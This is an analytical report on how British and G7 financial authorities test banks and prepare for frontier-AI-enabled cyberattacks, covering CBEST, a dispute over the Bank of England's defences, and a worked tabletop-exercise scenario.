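None of these measures makes CBEST more frequent. Regulators could hardly run a full assessment of every bank each year, and banks would struggle to fix one set of findings before the next arrived. But banks could run shorter tests every few months, using AI agents to look for exposed systems, weak passwords and missing patches. The model would probably cost little compared with a team of human testers, although staff would have to check its findings. Regulators could then keep CBEST for attacks that short tests simulate badly, such as a slow attack through a supplier or a phone call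 to the help desk. Adding short tests would be a better response to fast-moving technology than speeding up the whole programme.

### The dispute over the Bank of England's own defences

An attack on the Bank itself could do more damage than an attack on any of the firms it tests, because the Bank runs CHAPS and the banks' reserve accounts. If those stopped, even a bank with perfect defences could not settle its large payments in the normal way.

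In a July 2026 Daily Mail article about the dangers of frontier AI, Connor Axiotes described the Bank's cyber defences as unsophisticated. In *Letter from the Governor to the Daily Mail*, published on 23 July, Bailey (2026) agreed that the threat was serious but called the claim about the Bank "totally wrong, unfounded and dangerous". He wrote that the Bank had the right investment, expertise and capabilities and worked closely with the NCSC. He would not discuss its defences in detail for security reasons.

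Bailey had been slightly more specific two weeks earlier, when he told the Treasury Committee about the Bank's work with AI companies, but he described the work and not its results. His assurance alone doesn't show whether the Bank could keep out a capable attacker, and as Governor he has an obvious reason to sound confident. But his refusal to give details is no evidence that Axiotes was right, because a well-defended central bank would refuse too.

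Public records reveal little about how vulnerable the Bank's main payment system is to attack. A technical fault stopped the system in August 2023, but this does not show that an attacker could get in. The Bank replaced the core of the system in April 2025, so earlier failures are a poor guide to the current system. No publicly known attack has stopped the system, which is mildly reassuring, but for most of its history attackers did not have the AI models available in 2026.

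Stress tests and penetration tests give supervisors good information about where banks are weak, but they cannot prove that a bank is ready. CBEST testers regularly find serious weaknesses, and CORST is voluntary and has no pass mark. Bailey's statement to Mail readers that the Bank requires banks to "prove" their readiness through such tests is therefore too strong.

The Bank could let outsiders check more of its security without helping attackers. After its payment system failed for most of a day in October 2014, it commissioned the accounting firm Deloitte to review the failure and published the report. An independent team could attack the Bank's systems as CBEST testers attack a commercial bank's. It could then give the details to the Treasury Committee in private and publish a short judgement on whether the Bank had fixed the most serious weaknesses. The public would still have to trust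 the reviewers, but would have a source besides a newspaper columnist and the Governor.

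## The G7 exercise and what it can test

The Bank of England can test only firms that operate in Britain. If attackers used one software flaw to stop Northbank and banks in Paris and Tokyo on the same morning, a different country's authorities would be in charge of each bank, and a decision in one country could hold up payments in the other two. The exercises the G7 agreed on in October 2026 would let the authorities practise making such decisions together.

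### How the G7 reached its decision

On 18 May, Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, told G7 finance ministers and central bank governors in Paris that they should respond to any attack together. She wanted them to agree how by the leaders' summit in Évian a month later, according to the Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki* (2026). The ministers discussed frontier AI over a private lunch, and she would not tell reporters what the others had said. The next day they agreed that their experts would exchange more information and look for best practices, according to the agency's *Summary of the Joint Press Conference by Minister Katayama* (2026).

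The leaders added little to this. In the Évian statement of 17 June, which the Prime Minister of Canada published, they asked finance ministers and governors to "further discuss" the opportunities and risks of AI with supervisors, global financial institutions and technology companies. They also asked the G7 Cyber Expert Group to share more information and identify best practices, which the ministers had already agreed to in May.

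Finance ministers approved the exercises at the Bangkok meeting on 15 October, after their deputies had discussed the idea, according to *Большая семерка устраивает учения против боевых нейросетей, пока банкиры спешно переписывают инструкции* (Antipov, 2026), which draws on the Reuters report of 16 October. A Japanese finance ministry official said the authorities would check whether their current response plans were adequate for frontier AI, then revise their guidelines. The G7's financial authorities will write the scenarios, and private financial firms may join some of the exercises.

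Katayama called the agreement a big step forward. She said "the G7 and others" would hold tabletop exercises, according to the finance ministry's record as cited in 春夏冬 (2026), *片山財務相、バンコクのG20に「ほぼ全員が本人出席、意味あった」 第2次補正は「予断持てず」*, but she did not explain who the others might be. The French presidency's communiqué was vaguer, describing a discussion of ways to strengthen "collective preparedness". Radiocor read this as partial confirmation of a Financial Times report about the exercises. The agreement is probably real, since Katayama was at the meeting and her ministry gave details, but the other six countries have committed themselves to much less in public.

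The Financial Times described simulated AI attacks on the largest banks, according to Kommersant's *Страны G7 проведут ИИ-стресс-тесты для банков* (2026). Kommersant suggested that these could become the equivalent of the bank capital stress tests that regulators introduced after the 2008 crisis. The comparison is overstated, because a capital stress test estimates each bank's losses, while the main participants in these exercises will be officials talking through decisions.

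When Katayama made the announcement, officials had not given a date, length, list of participants or detailed scenario, or said whether they would publish the results. The US takes over the G7 presidency from France in 2027, so it will have more influence over the design of the first exercise if the exercise is delayed until then.

### The Cyber Expert Group and its earlier exercises

The G7's Cyber Expert Group already runs exercises of this kind. The group was founded in 2015 and includes the European Union as well as the seven countries, according to an official text that the Compliance Alliance reposted. Members also use it to share information and work together during an incident. The US Treasury and the Bank of England chaired it jointly in 2024.

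The group's exercises have been getting closer together:

| Exercise | Invented attack | Authorities | Private firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 (three days) | Malware in a technical component used across finance | 24 | From four countries |
| 17 April 2024 | Large attack on market infrastructures and financial firms in all G7 countries | 23 | Yes |
| 18 May 2026 | Large attack across all G7 countries | Number not given | None mentioned |
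| Planned in October 2026 | Attack using frontier AI | Not announced | Possible in some scenarios |

When the Banque de France organised the 2019 exercise, years before Mythos, the G7 was already worried about shared technology. The main aim of the 2024 exercise was to help authorities communicate and coordinate their responses, according to the UK government's *G7 Cyber Expert Group conducts cross-border coordination exercise in the financial sector* (2024). The Banque de France listed finance ministries, central banks, bank supervisors and market authorities among the participants.

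The same four kinds of authority took part in the May 2026 exercise, according to the G7 Cyber Expert Group's *G7 2026 Cross Border Coordination Exercise (CBCE)* (2026). The group's description does not mention AI. Anthropic had disclosed Mythos only the month before, so the organisers had probably written most of the scenario by then. The exercise ended on the day Katayama was in Paris asking for a coordinated response.

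The group has also adopted a long-term strategy for holding exercises more often and more regularly. The October plan could be the next step in that strategy or a separate programme. EconoTimes treats the new exercises as separate from the May one, but the group could still run them. That would make sense, because it has the contacts and has run exercises three times.

The group writes guidance between exercises. In 2020 it advised authorities to plan exercises as a series over several years, starting with simple discussions and moving to more demanding tests. In 2025 it published best practice on reconnecting firms after an attack. On 3 December that year it added principles for responding collectively to an incident, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *G7 Cyber Expert Group Publishes Fundamental Elements of Collective Cyber Incident Response* (2025). The principles are meant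 to make national arrangements more compatible but are not binding, as Dallas Express' *G7 Unveils New Cybersecurity Guidelines To Protect Global Finance* (2025) noted.

The G7 Cyber Expert Group (2025) also issued a statement on AI before Mythos. The group expected AI to help attackers write convincing personal messages, search networks and code for weaknesses, and produce malware that is harder to detect. It expected defenders to use AI to decide which flaws to patch first and to summarise incidents for security staff. The version published by the UK government includes a list of questions for financial institutions, one of which is whether they have updated their incident plans for attacks that use AI. The October exercises would test the authorities on much the same point.

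### How a tabletop exercise works

The organisers first decide what they want to find out. A good aim is to answer a question whose answer may be no, such as whether three countries can agree within an hour to disconnect a bank. "Improve preparedness" is a poor aim because organisers could claim to have achieved it after almost any exercise.

They then write a scenario with the help of technical experts and break it into "injects", new information released at set times. Participants act in their own roles and should receive only the information they would have in a real crisis. A supervisor in Paris, for example, learns about a breach in Tokyo only if someone in Tokyo decides to tell her. After each inject, a facilitator asks what the participants would do, whether they have the legal power to do it and how long it would take. Observers write down the answers.

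An exercise tests more if participants stay in their own offices, with their usual phones and perhaps without email for an hour, than if they all sit in one conference room. In the same room, a British official can ask her Japanese counterpart a question directly, but in a real attack she would have to find his number, and it might be 3 a.m. where he is.

After the exercise, the participants review what went wrong. Each problem needs a named person to fix it, a deadline, and a check in the next exercise that the fix works. This review is the easiest part to neglect because by then everyone has gone back to their normal work.

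### A worked scenario

In this invented example, banks in many countries use the same program to send batches of payments. An attacker using AI agents finds a flaw in the program and starts changing the account numbers in customers' payments. It is a Tuesday in January, and all times are London time.

| Time | New information | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 01:00 | A Tokyo bank finds changes to 3,000 outgoing payments | Whom to tell |
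| 06:30 | Northbank and a Paris bank find similar changes; the supplier confirms the flaw and promises a patch by 15:00 | Whether to disconnect the banks |
| 08:00 | Northbank and the Paris bank, both large bond dealers, cannot settle their trades | Whether to close the bond market |
| 10:00 | A fake video shows a central bank governor closing every bank that uses the program | What to say publicly |
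| 11:00 | An AI company discovers that the attacker is using its model | Whether to ask it to suspend the model |
| 15:00 | The patch arrives | When to reconnect the banks |

**Whom to tell.** At 01:00 the Japanese regulator suspects the program but cannot prove it. If the agents are breaking into four banks an hour, a warning at 02:00 instead of 06:30 could spare up to 18 banks, provided those banks can block the attack as soon as they hear of it. If the suspicion is wrong, banks around the world may switch off a safe program and delay people's wages. The regulator could send other authorities the technical signs of the attack without naming the Tokyo bank. Those authorities could then search for them, and a leak would be less likely to start a run on the bank.

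**Whether to disconnect a bank.** Disconnecting Northbank would stop it from sending further altered payments, but also genuine ones. The authorities in London and Paris could easily disagree about whether to do it. If Northbank lost its euro payments and kept its sterling ones, a British importer could pay its staff but not its French supplier. Depositors might also take the French decision to disconnect the bank as a sign that the British were hiding something. The officials do not have to make the same choice, but each should know what the other is about to do and why.

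**Whether to close a market.** Dealers are still agreeing trades with the two affected banks, which can't settle them. If the bond market stays open, unsettled trades will build up all day. Closing it would hurt any fund that has to sell bonds for cash, as British pension funds did in September 2022, and some trading would probably move to markets that stayed open. A better first step might be to stop new trades with the two banks and give them until the evening to settle the old ones. The clearing house would then have to accept the risk that prices move before then. The facilitator should ask who can order each of these steps, because it may be a different body in each country.

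**What to say publicly.** By 10:00 people are queuing at cash machines. Several hours ago Tokyo announced an "isolated incident", which is now plainly wrong. A joint statement would be reassuring, but if seven countries approve the text one after another and each takes 40 minutes, approval will take four hours and 40 minutes. The countries could all review the text at the same time, or agree on most of the wording before any attack. The first version only needs to establish that the video is fake, explain which services still work and give the time of the next update.

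An exercise on frontier AI should include the decision of whether to suspend a model that an attacker is using, which earlier G7 scenarios probably didn't need. The AI company can close the attacker's account, but the attacker may have others under stolen identities. Suspending the model for everyone would stop those too, but it would also cut off dozens of banks that are using the model to look for altered payments. If the attacker is running an open-weight model on private machines, there is no account to close.

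**When to reconnect.** Northbank installs the patch and wants to resume payments. The patch removes the flaw but not anything the attacker left behind, so other banks will want evidence that Northbank's systems are clean. If officials in London accept a report from Northbank's own engineers and officials in Paris insist on an outside investigator, Northbank could rejoin one payment system days before the other. The group's 2025 guidance on reconnection was written for this kind of problem, and the exercise would show whether officials use it.

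### What it can find out

Some of the most useful problems an exercise can find are mundane, such as out-of-date emergency contacts. If 23 authorities each list two contacts, and each entry has a 5% chance of being out of date, the chance that the whole list is correct is only about 9% (0.95⁴⁶). On average, two or three entries will be wrong. Equifax's missed patch in 2017 began with an out-of-date list of recipients, so this weakness is serious even though it is easy to fix. Because people change jobs, a list that was right in May may be wrong by December. A short test call every month would keep it more accurate than a large exercise every two years.

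An exercise can also show where different jurisdictions' laws work badly together. Under EU rules, a bank must send its first report within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. An American bank has 36 hours after determining that a serious incident has happened. Even if both banks obeyed the law, authorities in Washington could learn of the same attack a day later than those in Paris. Confidentiality rules may then limit what supervisors can pass on. Finance ministries cannot change these laws during an exercise, but they can find out which facts they can already share and prepare agreements for sharing the rest.

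The 2026 scenario covered all seven countries, so it may well have revealed some slow decisions, which are easy to see once somebody times them. Delays do more harm in an AI-enabled attack because agents can keep trying new banks while officials wait for a meeting. The organisers could run the same scenario twice, with the attack spreading over two days the first time and six hours the second. Any decision that worked in the slow version and failed in the fast one would need a shorter approval process or an official with authority to act alone.

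### What it cannot find out

A tabletop exercise cannot show that a bank's systems would recover. When the facilitator asks Northbank how soon it can send payments, an executive might answer 19 hours, the figure from its improved recovery plan, and nobody in the room could check it. If finding the intruder took longer than planned, recovery could take 33 hours. The officials would then have planned for the bank to be back on Tuesday night or early Wednesday, but it would still be down on Wednesday morning.

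In the Bank of Canada's notice of the May exercise (2026), Governor Tiff Macklem said that cross-border exercises let authorities "test and align" their preparedness and improve resilience. That claim is reasonable for communication and decisions between authorities, but not for backups and payment machines, which need technical tests.

The organisers can reduce the problem by using recovery times that banks have measured in rehearsals, where these exist, and adding delays for the parts of recovery that nobody can rehearse. They could also ask a few banks to perform one real task during the exercise, such as restoring a copy of the previous day's payments on an isolated computer. This would expose some of the most optimistic assumptions, though it would not prove that the financial system could recover.

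People also behave differently when no money is at stake. Disconnecting an invented bank is easy, especially in front of colleagues who expect decisiveness. In a real crisis, the same official would worry about lawsuits, angry ministers and being wrong. A tabletop exercise therefore probably overstates how fast officials would act, even if the organisers time everything accurately.

### Who needs to take part

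Kommersant reported that the Dutch finance minister, Eelco Heinen, asked in Bangkok how countries should deal with the risks when only a few own the technology but the whole world could suffer. The Netherlands is outside the G7 but has some representation through the EU. Many countries with large financial sectors, such as Switzerland, Singapore and China, have none. When ransomware hit ICBC's American brokerage in 2023, its Chinese parent provided the money to cover its debt. In a G7 exercise based on that case, participants would have to guess what the Chinese authorities would do.

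Inviting every important country would make the exercise unwieldy, and G7 members will not want to reveal their weaknesses to states that might attack them. They could still share the less sensitive results. An agreed way to warn foreign supervisors, or a standard set of evidence required before reconnecting a bank, would be useful even to countries that never see the scenario. The FSB, whose members include China and India, could pass these on. Katayama's phrase "and others" could allow wider participation, but it is too vague to count as a commitment.

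Technology companies are a more obvious gap. The software supplier in the worked scenario writes the patch, and a cloud company may be the only one able to isolate an infected service. If neither takes part, officials will have to make up the companies' responses. In his August letter, Bailey urged technology providers as well as financial firms to prepare for more severe disruption, Martin reported. But Antipov's account of the G7 plan mentions only private financial firms as possible participants.

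Leaders of AI companies already meet senior politicians, and joined a working lunch at the Évian summit on 17 June, according to the Policy Center for the New South. Japan has gone further by setting up a 36-member working group on Mythos that includes large banks, the Bank of Japan and the Japanese units of Anthropic and OpenAI, as Okasaka reported for Reuters in May. It would be sensible for the G7 to include AI companies in the parts of an exercise that depend on them, though they need not hear everything supervisors say about individual banks.

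Access to the strongest models also varies between countries. iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reports that the leaders considered a "trusted partners" scheme at Évian to deal with this. In the worked scenario, British banks with a frontier model might finish checking their code by lunchtime while banks elsewhere need several days. The organisers should not assume that every country has the same tools, because the exercise would then hide a difference that affects who can safely reconnect.

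The G7 also splits responsibility for the subject between groups. National cybersecurity agencies, which usually know most about a new attack, have their own working group, which met in Paris on 27 May and discussed AI, according to France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI (2026). The digital and technology ministers met online on 20 October, five days after Bangkok, to discuss frontier AI security, and raised the option of a high-level expert group (春夏冬, 2026, *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*). The published lists of participants in the 2024 and 2026 financial exercises include no cybersecurity agencies. Adding them would probably improve the next exercise more than adding another finance official.

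### Secrecy and follow-up

The notices of the 2024 and 2026 exercises describe the participants and the general scenario but give no findings. Some secrecy is justified, as it is in the Bank of England's stress tests, but secrecy also makes it easy to repeat an exercise every few years without fixing anything.

The May 2026 exercise tested "key improvements identified through previous simulations and workshops", according to the G7 Cyber Expert Group. This suggests that members followed up on earlier lessons, and the guidance on reconnection and collective response addresses the right problems. But the group did not name the improvements or publish how well they worked, so outsiders cannot tell whether the seven countries would warn one another faster in 2026 than in 2019.

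The group could publish a few overall figures without identifying any authority. The most informative would be the time from the first report of an attack to the first cross-border warning, and the share of actions from the previous exercise that members had completed. If that share was low, the authorities would do better to finish those actions and run the same scenario again than to move on to a larger, more dramatic AI scenario.
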